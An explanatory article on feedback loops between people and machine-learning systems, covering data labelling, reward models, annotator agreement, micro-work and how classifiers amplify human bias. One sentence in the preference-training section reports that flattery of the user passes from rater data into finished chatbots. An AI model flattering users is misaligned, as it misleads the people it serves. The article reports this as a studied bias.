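# How People and Machines Copy and Set Themselves Apart from Each Other When Each Trains the Other

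## The loop between labelling, training and teaching

A learning loop is a cycle in which people's judgements train a machine and the machine's output then changes people's judgements or behaviour. In a simple example, someone looks at a photograph from a wildlife camera and records that the animal is a gazelle. A program called a classifier learns from thousands of such records to sort photographs by species. It then sorts a new batch, and the clearest photographs of gazelles become practice pictures for a newcomer who has never had to tell a gazelle from an impala. The newcomer learns from these pictures and starts recording species too, and those records go into the classifier's next round of training.

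In such a cycle, either side can come to resemble the other or move away from it. *Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) describes the same cycle beyond picture sorting, in recommender systems, the programs that suggest videos, products or driving routes. Users' choices supply the training data, the trained system influences their next choices, and those choices feed the next training. Pedreschi and colleagues acknowledge that librarians and friends gave recommendations long before these systems existed, but they see online systems as different mainly in reach and pace. These systems are everywhere, record each suggestion and response, and can retrain with little human oversight.

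The phrase "human in the loop" often means only that a person supervises or corrects a machine. According to *Humanwashing* (2026), the image of a loop fits systems that learn from people's feedback over repeated rounds, but it misleads when writers extend it to every decision that a person and a machine reach together. Feedback that only improves the machine is half of a learning loop, because a complete loop also changes the people.

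### From labels to a classifier

A label is a judgement attached to an example, such as "gazelle" for a photograph, "spam" for an email or "rude" for a comment. The people who supply labels are called annotators or labellers. Their judgements can be wrong, and even careful annotators can disagree about a blurred animal and may never agree about rudeness. Many projects therefore keep gold-standard items, which are examples whose correct labels experts have already fixed, to train new annotators and check everyone's accuracy.

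The classifier learns to recognise gazelles from labelled pictures, without anyone writing it a rule. The program turns a picture into numbers, passes them through layers of connected units, and produces a score for every class, such as 0.6 for gazelle, 0.3 for impala and 0.1 for zebra. Before training, the strengths of the connections (the "weights") are arbitrary, and so are the scores. Training compares the scores with the annotator's label. If the label is "impala", then 0.3 was too low, and the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have raised it. This method is usually called deep learning, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also centres its description of it on adjusting connection strengths after mistakes. After many pictures, the weights settle at values that reproduce most of the labels. Developers then test the classifier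 on labelled pictures that they kept out of the training, since a program can do well on familiar pictures by memorising them.

The classifier therefore approximates the annotators' labelling, including their errors. If annotators tend to call every distant antelope a gazelle, the classifier probably will too, and testing will not reveal the problem if the same annotators labelled the test pictures. The classifier is also limited to its list of classes. Given a picture of a species that nobody has labelled, it still divides its scores among the species on the list, sometimes with great confidence in a wrong one.

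The scores have a second use, which closes the loop. A picture with a high score is probably a clear case, which suits a beginner. A picture whose scores are nearly even is a poor first lesson but worth having an annotator label, because the label adds information that the machine's weights do not yet contain. Active learning is the practice of sending annotators the pictures about which the machine is least certain. Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, object that it treats people as "oracles" and assumes they are content to work as efficient labelling machines. Machine-guided training, in which a machine chooses the examples or the order in which a person learns, can use the same scores, but its purpose is to improve the person rather than the machine.

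### From raters' choices to a model's habits

Most requests to a chatbot, such as one from someone panicking about tomorrow's presentation, have no single correct reply to use as a label. Preference training therefore relies on comparisons. Developers start with a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. They have already trained it to answer questions instead of just continuing the text. The model writes two replies to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers use this method because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

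The raters' choices then train a second model, the reward model, which assigns any reply a numerical score. The standard formula is the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. If reply A has score *a* and reply B has score *b*, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

The probability that a rater picks one reply over another depends only on the gap between their scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, about 73% for a reply that leads by one point, and about 88% for one that leads by two. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the rater's choice. The penalty is about 0.13 if the chosen reply was already two points ahead, so the model changes little, but about 2.13 if it was two points behind,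 which leads to a much larger correction.

In the last stage, the language model writes replies to a wide range of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning procedure alters the language model's weights. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the aim as making preferred answers more probable and unfavoured ones less so. The change applies to whole replies and carries over to prompts that no rater saw, so raters' separate choices become a habit in the model, even one that no rater asked for. If replies with bullet points win 55 of 100 comparisons, the reward model can learn that slight preference, and training can then push the language model to use bullet points far more than 55% of the time. Developers limit this by penalising drift from the starting model, with mixed success. Lambert lists wordiness, formatting habits and flattery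 of the user among the biases that pass from preference data into finished models.

A preferred answer may also be incorrect, because the rater only picks the better of two replies, and both may be wrong. Raters in this procedure select replies rather than write them, so the model learns their preferences, not their writing style. A rater who writes plainly may still reward ornate answers.

People now supply only some of these comparisons. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human comparison costs a dollar or more, while one from another language model costs less than a cent. The exact mix of human and model comparisons used to train the latest models is not public, although large developers still regard human preference data as a competitive advantage. A habit in a finished chatbot may therefore come from human raters, from another model's comparisons, or from the text the chatbot was first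 trained on.

### Imitation and differentiation, in direct and indirect loops

Imitation is any change, intended or not, that makes one side's judgements, words or methods more like the other's. A classifier imitates its annotators because it is trained to reproduce their labels. An annotator also imitates the classifier if, after a month of working with its selections, they begin to distinguish gazelle from impala the way it does, perhaps without noticing.

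Differentiation is a change that makes one side less like the other. A writer may drop a turn of phrase because readers have begun to associate it with chatbots. An annotator may learn which pictures the classifier gets wrong and concentrate on those. The same annotator may also copy the classifier on common animals while becoming the specialist for rare ones.

In a direct loop, the people who label are also the people the machine teaches. *Mutual Learning in Human-AI Interaction* (Østerlund, Crowston and colleagues, 2024) describes one in Gravity Spy, where a classifier determines which images of detector noise volunteers see at each stage of their training, and the volunteers' labels are added to the classifier's training set. In an indirect loop, one group labels or rates and a different group learns from the machine. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with the help of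 40 labellers from the hiring platforms Upwork and ScaleAI, according to *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022). The people who read the model's output were mostly users of games, chatbots and writing tools that programmers had built on it.

If such readers pick up a model's phrasing (the word "delve" is the best-known suspected example), the preferences of a few dozen raters may influence how people who have never heard of those raters write. The loop closes when these people's writing enters the training data of later models. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) treats this step as the most pressing worry, because removing machine-made text from a training set leaves in the text of people whose writing models have already changed.

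A researcher studying a direct loop can follow one person's labels before and after the teaching. This is rarely possible in an indirect loop, because the raters work for one firm, the users are elsewhere, and outsiders can seldom see the records that would connect them. Many products also blur the line between raters and users. When a chatbot shows a user two replies and asks which is better, the user briefly acts as a rater. Lambert notes that some applications use these choices to train future models, while others use them only to evaluate current ones.

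### Telling imitation from other changes

People and machines can become more alike without either copying the other. Three checks help distinguish copying from other causes: whether the change appears when the machine's answer is absent, whether there is a comparison group, and whether both sides might agree only because both are right.

When an annotator labels a picture, sees the classifier's label and then revises towards it, the revision shows that the annotator took the classifier's advice on that picture. If the annotator's first answers to new pictures also drift towards the classifier's over several weeks, the annotator is doing more than taking advice, because those answers come before any advice is given. Similarly, a chatbot may have written an email full of chatbot phrases, but the same phrases in an unscripted conversation came from the speaker. A change is internalised if it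 persists when the person acts without the machine. Østerlund and colleagues draw on a similar standard from the theory of learning, which separates tasks a person can do alone, tasks they can do only with help, and tasks they cannot do even with help. Being able to do alone a task that once required help is evidence of learning. A test five minutes after the machine is switched off does not show how long the change will last.

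Even without a machine, annotators improve with practice, get tired and pick up tips from colleagues. A comparison group of similar people who do the same work without the machine, or with a different one, shows how much of the change would have happened anyway. Pedreschi and colleagues say that controlled studies of this kind can establish causes, which observational records cannot do however large they are. They add that such studies require access to a platform's users and software, and that results from a narrow setting may not hold outside it.

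It is also hard to stop users in the two comparison groups from interacting, as *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) notes of platforms in general. If the machine's influence spreads through that contact, the groups become more alike and the measured effect comes out too small. The problem is probably worse with chatbots, since people who never open one still read text by people who do, and *The social consequences of AI delegation* casts doubt on whether an AI-free baseline of human behaviour still exists. Records from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 are a partial substitute because they show the earlier trend, though nobody can be certain how it would have continued.

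Even a good comparison group may leave it unclear who moved towards whom. To find out, Pedreschi and colleagues want data from every turn of the loop: what the system suggested, how people responded, and how the system was retrained on those responses. The data sets they reviewed typically held only people's choices at one moment, without the suggestions that came before them.

When two parties agree because both are right, their agreement can be mistaken for imitation. If a classifier sorting pictures of two species is right 95% of the time, a newcomer is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of the pictures. If the newcomer then reaches 90% by studying a printed field guide, without ever seeing the classifier's output, agreement rises to 86% even though neither has copied the other. The informative pictures are the ones the classifier gets wrong, which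 gold-standard items can identify. A newcomer who learned from the field guide will still be right on about 90% of those pictures, while one who has learned to see them as the classifier does will get them wrong more often than the comparison group.

Questions of taste and wording have no correct answer. Two people cannot both settle on "delve" over "explore" because it is the right word, so a shift towards one of them is better evidence of influence than a shift towards a correct answer would be. The shared wording may still have a common source. Language models learned their vocabulary from human writing, so a chatbot and a newspaper columnist may share a phrase because the chatbot learned it from columnists.

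## What labelling work asks people to do, and how it changes them

Annotators may also agree because someone taught them to. A project that pays five people to judge whether comments are rude needs one usable label per comment, so it spends time and money getting the five to judge alike before training the classifier. Imitation in a learning loop often begins at this stage, as each annotator learns to judge like the others or like the expert who wrote the rules. The classifier then learns from their labels.

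### Teaching annotators to agree

Most projects start with written guidelines that define each label, give examples and settle awkward cases, such as whether a quoted insult counts as rude. Annotators then practise on examples, and someone corrects their mistakes.

*Efficient Object Annotation via Speaking and Pointing* (2019) describes strict training for annotators, who named the objects in photographs aloud while pointing at them. They had to use only names from a set list, so someone who would normally say "couch" had to say "sofa" if that was the listed word. In early trials, annotators without the list on screen found fewer objects than those who could see it, so annotators had to memorise it during training. They got feedback after every image and, after 80 images, totals for recall (the share of the objects present that they had named) and precision (the share of their answers that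 were right). Anyone who missed the targets could repeat the training as many times as they liked, but only those who met them went on to the paid task. After training, annotators rarely used a name that wasn't on the list.

More recent academic projects require more of recruits before the work begins. Candidates for *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), which concerns arguments that leave a step unstated, needed full professional English and had to pass a screening task, then label a training batch on their own. *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants* (2025) reports that new annotators on a terrorism database, all of whom hold at least a master's degree, attend about eight hours of presentations and then spend 25 to 40 hours on practice documents.

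Training can also deliberately leave room for individual judgement. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025), a study of how people and language models explain their answers, used four research assistants and three professional annotators with a background in teaching and examining English. Two researchers marked the annotators' practice answers and sent them back so that the annotators could learn from their mistakes. The annotators had to converge on the answers but could justify them in different ways. The guide contained no example explanations because the team did not want to fix anyone's idea of what a good explanation looks like.

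Companies that recruit raters and expert trainers for commercial chatbots seldom publish this much detail, so it is hard to tell how closely their methods match. Even researchers often leave it out. *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (2019) examined machine-learning papers about social media and similar data, and found that only 11, about 15%, described training in which annotators received feedback or could discuss their decisions. That count excluded papers that mentioned only giving annotators instructions, and some teams may have trained their annotators without saying so.

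Correcting labellers means deciding whose reading is correct. *Can Large Language Models Unlock Novel Scientific Research Ideas?* (2024) had two doctoral students pick out ideas for future research in scientific papers. An expert first annotated 20 papers from each field, and the team then corrected the students' "misinterpretations". On the next 20 papers per field, the students found at least 95% of the ideas on average, and their final agreement score was 0.94 out of 1. Some of the misinterpretations were surely mistakes, but others may have been defensible readings that the expert did not share. The score would be just as high in either case.

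*Finding Trolls Under Bridges* (2022) hired pairs of Irish, Jewish and Puerto Rican annotators to spot motifs, recurring story elements that carry a special meaning for members of a culture. They were chosen because they knew things outsiders did not. The annotators could not discuss their labels during the week. At a two-hour meeting each week, they settled their disagreements so that each pair gave a single answer, and the settled labels became the training data.

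### What an agreement score rewards

Two people who label at random will still agree some of the time, and when there are only two labels they will agree often. Projects therefore tend to report a score that subtracts the agreement expected by chance. The best known, for two annotators, is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the share of examples on which two labellers would match if each assigned labels at random, at their usual rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

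Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe sort 100 photographs, of which 50 show gazelles and 50 show impalas. Ten of the impalas are far from the camera. Ana and Ben take all ten for gazelles and get everything else right, while Chloe gets all 100 right. Ana and Ben agree on every picture, so their kappa is 1. Chloe and Ana agree on 90. Ana answers "gazelle" 60 times and Chloe 50 times, so their chance agreement is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5, and

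κ = (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8

| Annotator | Correct answers | Answers matching the majority | Average kappa with the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90 | 100 | 0.9 |
| Ben | 90 | 100 | 0.9 |
| Chloe | 100 | 90 | 0.8 |

Chloe is the most accurate annotator, but she agrees with the majority least often. If the project settles each label by majority vote, ten impalas go into the training data as gazelles. If it pays only for answers that match the majority, she loses money on ten correct answers, and if it drops everyone who matches less than 95% of the time, it drops her. She can raise her agreement by calling every distant antelope a gazelle, which would lift all three kappas to 1 but cut her accuracy to 90%. She might do this in good faith. If the only feedback she gets is "wrong", she may conclude that she has been misjudging distant impalas.

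Gold-standard items protect someone like Chloe if they include distant impalas and the experts labelled those correctly. Attention checks are easy examples mixed into the work to catch people who click without looking, so they don't penalise a careful worker who disagrees with the others. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) describes a picture-labelling project in which 2,571 people each labelled 200 images with 10 such checks in between. The project's researchers set the pass mark at 75%.

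The stakes are higher for people who live on this income. On Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, clients can reject finished work without paying for it, and rejections lower the approval rate that other clients use to choose workers. The sociologist Casilli (2025) adds in *Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence* that getting paid on some task platforms is so difficult that certain work earns nothing. Workers in that position have good reason to give the answer they expect from the client or the other annotators, even when they disagree with it.

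### Preparing, verifying and impersonating AI

Much labelling is micro-work, meaning short online tasks that a platform gives to whoever is available. Tubaro, Casilli and Coville (2020), in *The trainer, the verifier, the imitator*, studied it in France in 2017 and 2018. They posted a questionnaire as a paid task on the French platform Foule Factory, collected 908 complete responses, and analysed what respondents wrote about their last task there. They invited 72 of them to follow-up interviews. They also interviewed 14 French workers on international platforms, three African workers who served French clients, and three clients and platform owners, and compared all this with what the platforms advertised. The study covers one country and predates ChatGPT, so it is better evidence of which kinds of task exist than of how common each is now.

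The first role they identify is preparing AI, which means producing and labelling data. Workers read sentences aloud so that voice assistants could learn French accents, or thought up five ways to ask about the weather. They also identified the ground in photographs of tracks, which some thought was for a video game and others for a census of racetracks. Clients often explained little. In one task, workers had to mark the vegetables in pictures of salads. M., a teacher who did micro-work in her spare time, worked out that it was for a nutrition app. D., who was unemployed, could not understand why anyone would need this done, because surely everyone already knew what a tomato was.

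Some of these workers were already correcting a machine as they prepared data for it. A program drew rough outlines around the cars in a street scene, and the worker adjusted the edges. Such tools save time, but a worker who starts from the machine's outline may accept errors they would not have made on an unmarked picture.

Verification comes later, when a product is already in use. J. spent six months checking the French version of a well-known voice assistant. She listened to recordings, mostly 3 to 15 seconds long, of users who did not know that anyone was listening. She compared what she heard with the machine's transcript, corrected the mistakes and tagged background noises that might explain them. Her colleagues in other European countries followed the same guidelines in their own languages. The corrections became new training data.

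Tubaro and colleagues call the last role impersonation, in which a person does the job of a program that does not exist yet or cannot do it well enough. The founders of Julie Desk, a French start-up, sold an assistant that arranged meetings by email. For eight months they answered every request by hand and noted recurring patterns, which data scientists then turned into code. Once the program was running, it handled about 80% of requests correctly, while human operators corrected the rest and approved every reply before it went out. Google Duplex telephones restaurants to book tables, and in May 2019 people placed up to a quarter of its calls.

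At Julie Desk, the founders behaved as they wanted the future program to behave, and the program then copied them. A luxury travel start-up in the same study had no such learning loop, because no machine was learning from its workers. It advertised automated recommendations based on customers' social media, and its customers believed a machine was serving them, but workers in Madagascar did everything by hand. A disappointed intern told the researchers that the company did no machine learning.

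Cost explains part of this. Sorting a picture into a category could cost a client just a cent or two, but assigning every pixel to an object cost a few dollars per image. Machine learning also needs engineers and powerful computers, so a small company could find it cheaper to pay people to do the job directly.

Tubaro and colleagues expected all three roles to last, because new products need new data and finished products need checking. Language models now supply many of the comparisons that raters once made, and far more cheaply, so the simplest preparation work looks less secure than it did in 2020. Verification looks more likely to last, since someone still has to check whether the models' comparisons are good.

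### People who know that a machine is learning from them

Guidelines and pay push annotators towards particular answers. Experiments at Washington University in St. Louis suggest that people also change their answers without such pressure, because they believe a machine will learn from them.

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies that used the ultimatum game, a standard test of how much people care about fairness. Each study had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024). In the game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, which leaves both with nothing. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers below about 30% of the total. The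 researchers told some participants, but not others, that their choices would train an AI to make offers. Those who were told this rejected more unfair offers, whether or not they stood to gain from a fairer AI.

An earlier paper, *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), describes the design in more detail. Each participant received 24 offers of a share of $10, half supposedly from an AI and half from another person. Offers of $1 to $3 counted as unfair. In the first experiment, with 213 people, the trainers expected to face their AI in a later session, so they could have been training it to make them better offers. The second experiment therefore added a group who knew that only other people would face their AI. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as those training an AI for themselves. TRIADS, the university institute that funded the work,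 mentions a further version in which nobody would face the AI, and describes the results as remarkably similar.

Treiman and colleagues chart the acceptance rates but don't give the percentages. Their test results and group sizes imply that the average gap in accepting unfair offers was about a third of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much individuals differ) in the first experiment and two thirds in the second. These are moderate effects in psychology. Whether the offer came from a person or an AI made no clear difference.

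Acting fairly cost participants little in these games. The researchers picked one round at random and paid 5% of what the participant had earned in it, so turning down $3 meant losing only 15 cents, and only if that round was picked. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people might behave differently with larger sums. In every round, the trainers also saw a picture of a webcam and a reminder that their choice was training an AI, while the control group saw neither. Some trainers may have acted more fairly because they felt watched.

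In *Opting In?* (2026), Treiman, Ho and Kool let some participants decide whether to take part in AI training and whether to read how their data would be used. Most agreed to the training, and most skipped the explanation. Those who agreed without reading it behaved much like people who had never heard of the training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers. Knowing about the training was apparently not enough to change behaviour. But participants chose whether to read the explanation, and those who did may already have cared more about fairness. In ordinary products, where few people read the terms, the training data would come from a few people who are self-conscious about training the AI and many who behave as usual.

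The shift also outlasted the training. When former trainers played again, knowing that their choices would no longer be used to train an AI, they still rejected more unfair offers. Treiman and colleagues take this as a sign that the behaviour had become a habit. It meets the definition of an internalised change, though oddly people changed by teaching the AI rather than by learning from it. The second test used the same game, so some participants may only have wanted to be consistent with their earlier choices. The result also does not show that anyone became stricter about fairness in a shop or at work.

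Kool, one of the researchers, said of the first experiment that people weighed the consequences and gave up a little money to get better offers later. By 2024 he thought they might not be considering the future at all and "could just be taking the easy way out", because rejecting an unfair offer comes naturally.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, tried to separate these explanations in three experiments. This time the AI was learning how to respond to offers, and in a later session the participants or other people would be making offers to it. A calculating participant should accept unfair offers, which pays more straight away and trains the AI to accept them later. Participants rejected them anyway, and Treiman and colleagues conclude that people lean towards intuition when they train AI. The result is strong evidence against a simple pursuit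 of money, but the choices alone are weaker evidence of how long anyone thought, since a person can reflect carefully and still decide that fairness is worth giving up 15 cents.

An AI trained on these choices would learn a stricter standard than the same people apply when they aren't training one. That may suit a developer who wants a fair machine, but it is a problem for a developer who wants to predict how customers will react to a low offer.

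### Early labels and late labels

Annotators also change because they learn about the material. Someone who marks faulty readings from a weather station may flag 38 degrees in the first hour but accept it in the fifth, after seeing a whole July of readings, so the later label reflects more experience.

Shrestha, Habibelahian and colleagues (2023), in *Exploratory training*, point out that most systems assume annotators know the right answer and make occasional mistakes at a small, constant rate. Such errors are scattered across the data and tend to cancel out. But annotators who are still learning make most of their errors at the start, and those errors lean in one direction. For example, an annotator may label every hot day "faulty" during the first hour. A classifier that weights all the labels equally will then settle on a limit somewhere between the annotator's first idea and their last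 one. Active learning can make this worse, because it sends people the hardest examples while they still know least.

Shrestha and colleagues instead treat labelling as a game between two learners. The person revises their idea of what counts as faulty as they see more examples, and the system updates its model from the person's labels. The procedure aims for a stable state in which the two agree. In their user studies, this produced accurate results with fewer rounds of labelling than existing methods. But the two can still agree on something wrong. If the system never picks examples from a heatwave, they may settle on a limit that is too low.

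The most direct evidence of learning comes from an experiment in which people labelled the same texts twice. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) asked 25 people (psychologists, communication experts, teachers, parents and adolescents) to find 20 techniques of social influence in AI-written dialogues aimed at teenagers. Each person labelled 30 dialogues, then about 174 others over two weeks, and then the first 30 again from scratch.

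The psychologists and communication experts listed more possible consequences the second time, averaging 3.27 per dialogue, up from 2.28, while the other groups barely changed, from 2.45 to 2.51. Across all groups, descriptions tended to become more detailed, and annotators more often presented a consequence as possible where they had earlier treated it as certain. They also worked faster, taking 5.9 minutes per dialogue instead of 6.6. But their agreement on the techniques hardly rose, from 0.319 to 0.327 on a measure related to kappa that can handle more than two people.

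These annotators got better at the work without converging, which suggests that practice does not necessarily produce conformity. They had instructions, a training session and a question-and-answer session after the first round, but nobody marked their answers against a key. Markiewicz and colleagues admit that the improvement is uncertain, because the task has no gold-standard answers and a longer list of consequences may not be a truer one. There was also no comparison group, and anyone might see more in a dialogue on a second reading. Markiewicz and colleagues do report that the change was large enough to affect the performance of language models trained on the labels.

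Other projects found that annotators changed less. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) examines whether readers are annoyed by a figure of speech in research papers that contrasts one thing with another. Two annotators each saw 80 items a second time without warning. One kept 61 of the original labels and the other kept 67, and the few changes into and out of "annoying" showed no clear trend. One annotator did become harsher between two batches labelled on different days, but not within either batch, which looks more like a change of mood or standard than gradual learning.

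Among the 2,571 people in the picture-labelling project, *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* identifies only 18 whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second half of the session. People have little to learn about recognising a cat in a small photograph, and little time to get bored in one session. Large shifts are more likely when the categories are unfamiliar and the work goes on for weeks. A project can check for them with little effort by repeating early examples near the end, and can relabel the first batches if the answers have changed.

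### Routine, skill and refusal

Annotation can seem to make people machine-like, because annotators memorise a fixed vocabulary, apply someone else's rules and often do not know what the task is for. Amazon called Mechanical Turk "artificial artificial intelligence" and designed it so that a programmer could send a job to a person much as they would to an algorithm.

Some behavioural evidence is consistent with this. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people judged the feelings expressed in tweets. The typical time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in the training batch to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch, and all three gave longer and longer runs of the same label. The speed alone proves little, because people get faster at most things with practice, and the annotators took about as long over tweets they disagreed on as over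 those they agreed on. The longer runs are more suspicious because they could mean that people had begun to repeat labels out of habit, though similar tweets could also have happened to come together.

The claim wrongly treats uniform output as proof that the work is mechanical. J. had to decide whether a user had mumbled or a passing lorry had drowned out a word. The Puerto Rican annotators recognised motifs that an outsider would have missed. Annotators on the terrorism database need a week or more of training. All of them must choose from a short list of permitted answers, and the finished data set records their choices but not the knowledge behind them. Casilli argues that people accept an activity as real work when they can see its methods and difficulties, and that platforms hide these, partly by calling the workers "participants" or "contributors". On that account, the work looks mechanical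 mostly to the client.

The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that annotation makes people's answers more alike while they are doing it. Whether the habit persists after the work ends is largely untested. The object-naming project checked which words its annotators used during the task and had no reason to check which they used afterwards. The ultimatum-game studies come closest to testing this, and they did find a lasting habit. People who thought they were training a machine stubbornly used what discretion they had, at a small cost to themselves, to push it towards a standard nobody had asked them to teach.

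Outright refusal is harder for someone who needs the money. J. told the French researchers that she strongly disapproved of the privacy leaks that checking a machine's output can involve. Some annotators elsewhere quietly hand their tasks to a chatbot, which saves effort but defeats the purpose of hiring a person. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) includes interviews with people who would withdraw their data from AI training if they could, though they did not object to taking part in research itself. One of them, Fiona, had agreed to the use of her data and later found that in some settings she could not withdraw her consent. Another, Sabrina, was still doing data work but insisted that this did not mean she consented.

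## How a small human bias grows when a machine learns it and returns it

Participants in the ultimatum-game studies changed their answers because they knew that a machine would learn from those answers. People who label training data can also pass on a bias that nobody intends or notices. If most of them see the faces in a crowd as slightly sadder than they are, their labels will lean towards "sad". The error matters little in any one answer, but it could grow if a machine learns it, exaggerates it and returns it to people who did not have it.

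In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) followed such an error from people to a machine and back, in experiments with 1,401 participants in total. In the main experiment, one group labelled pictures and a different group saw the trained machine's answers, so the loop was indirect.

### From people to a network and back

Fifty people each looked at 100 arrays of 12 faces. The faces were blends of a sad and a happy photograph of the same person, ranked from 1 (entirely sad) to 50 (entirely happy). Each array appeared for half a second, and the participant then reported whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. The researchers built the arrays in mirror-image pairs, so that a face ranked 21 in one array became a face ranked 30 in its partner. Exactly half the arrays were therefore more sad, and any departure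 from half in someone's answers was a bias:

Bias = (C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ) / n − 0.5

Here n is the number of answers, and each C is 1 for "more sad" and 0 for "more happy". Someone who calls 70% of the arrays sad has a bias of 0.2, or 20 percentage points. Mistakes in opposite directions cancel out, so a person who guesses at random has a bias near zero despite being wrong half the time.

The participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time, a bias of 3 points. Most of the bias came from the beginning of the session, when the figure was nearly 57%. The figure then fell to about 52%. People were apparently correcting themselves, but the training data included both their early and later answers.

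Glickman and Sharot then trained a convolutional neural network, a common type of image classifier, on all 5,000 answers. They tested it on 300 new arrays, half of which were again more sad. The network classified 65% of the new arrays as more sad, so its bias was 15 percentage points, five times the bias in the labels.

Another 50 people first judged 150 arrays on their own, and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. They then judged 300 more in six blocks. For each array, they gave their own answer, saw the network's answer and could then change theirs. They changed it on about a third of the arrays where the network disagreed with them, and almost never where it agreed.

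Those revisions show only that people took advice, but their initial answers, which they gave before seeing the network's answer to the same array, also changed. The share of initial answers that were "more sad" rose from 50.7% in the first block to 61.4% in the last, and averaged 56.3% over all six.

By the end, the people had come close to the network's 65% without passing it. The network had first amplified the bias from 3 points to 15, and the people then imitated it.

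### Why noisy labels turn a lean into a rule

Glickman and Sharot trained the network on four sets of labels for the same arrays. It was nearly unbiased when the labels were correct, so its tendency to answer "more sad" was not built in. In the table, accuracy is agreement with the true answer, and bias is the number of percentage points by which the share of "more sad" answers exceeds 50%.

| Training labels | Accuracy of labels | Bias of labels | Accuracy of network | Bias of network |
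|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 0 | 96% | 1 |
| Correct, except for 3% switched to "more sad" | 97% | 3 | 94% | 3 |
| Participants' answers | 63% | 3 | 66% | 15 |
| Random, with 53% "more sad" | 50% | 3 | 50% | 50 |

Three of these sets had the same 3-point bias, but the network's bias was 3, 15 or 50 points, depending on how poorly the labels matched the faces.

This happens because a classifier usually reports only the class with the higher score. If the labels are random, nothing in an array helps to predict its label, so the best estimate of the probability of "more sad" is 0.53 every time, and the network answers "more sad" for every array. This matches 53% of the training labels, while answering "more sad" for a random 53% of arrays would match only about 50%. With nearly correct labels, most arrays have a clear answer, so a slight bias toward "more sad" changes the network's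 answer for very few of them.

The cases in between are easier to see in an illustration, whose numbers are not fitted to the study. Suppose that the probability of a "more sad" label is 0.5 + d + 0.03, where d is an array's true lean (positive if it is sad, negative if it is happy) and 0.03 is the labellers' shared bias. Across all the arrays, d follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of s. The labels are then 53% "more sad" on average, whatever the value of s. A model that has learned these probabilities perfectly and always picks the likelier label will answer "more sad" whenever d is above −0.03. The share of arrays for which this is true is

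Φ(0.03 / s)

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. The result is about 56% when s is 0.2, 66% when s is 0.075 and 84% when s is 0.03, and it approaches 100% as s nears zero. The model misclassifies the slightly happy arrays, those with d between −0.03 and 0. If the arrays differ widely, few of them fall in that narrow strip, but if they are all close to the middle, many do.

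The real network did worse than this perfect learner would have. Labels that are right 63% of the time correspond to an s of about 0.16 in the illustration, which gives a share of only 57%. But the network trained on participants' labels classified just 66% of new arrays correctly, compared with 96% after training on correct labels. Noise in the participants' labels probably kept the network from learning much of the difference between arrays, and the part it didn't learn could not outweigh the shared bias.

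The same network was still slightly more accurate than the answers it learned from (66% against 63%). A person comparing track records would have had some reason to listen to it, even though its errors leaned much more heavily in one direction.

Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, describe the same mechanism in photo tagging. Suppose two thirds of the women in a set of healthcare photographs are nurses and one third are doctors, and nothing in the pictures distinguishes them. A classifier that picks the likelier label tags every new photograph "nurse". If an equal number of these machine-tagged photographs is added to the original data, the share labeled "nurse" rises from 67% to 83%. A model that instead draws its label at random, choosing "nurse" two thirds of the time, leaves the share at 67%, but it is right only about 56% of the time, compared with 67% for the first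 classifier.

The position paper *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that cleaner data will not solve the problem, because language models typically exaggerate the biases in their training data and develop new ones, such as a preference for text written by a language model. In the faces experiment, however, cleaner labels would have helped a great deal, because the network did not amplify a 3-point bias when the labels were otherwise correct.

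### The same chain with people in the middle

To test whether the bias would grow without a machine, Glickman and Sharot replaced the network with 50 people. These people saw 100 arrays with the original participants' answers, then judged ten new arrays alone. They answered "more sad" 54.8% of the time, not reliably different from the original 53%. Another 50 people then saw these answers, just as the earlier group had seen the network's. Their initial answers averaged 51.5% "more sad", compared with 50.6% beforehand, and showed no clear rise over time.

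The comparison was not quite equal, since the network learned from 5,000 answers and each person from 100. But in a supplementary experiment where both learned from identical data, the network again amplified the bias more than people did.

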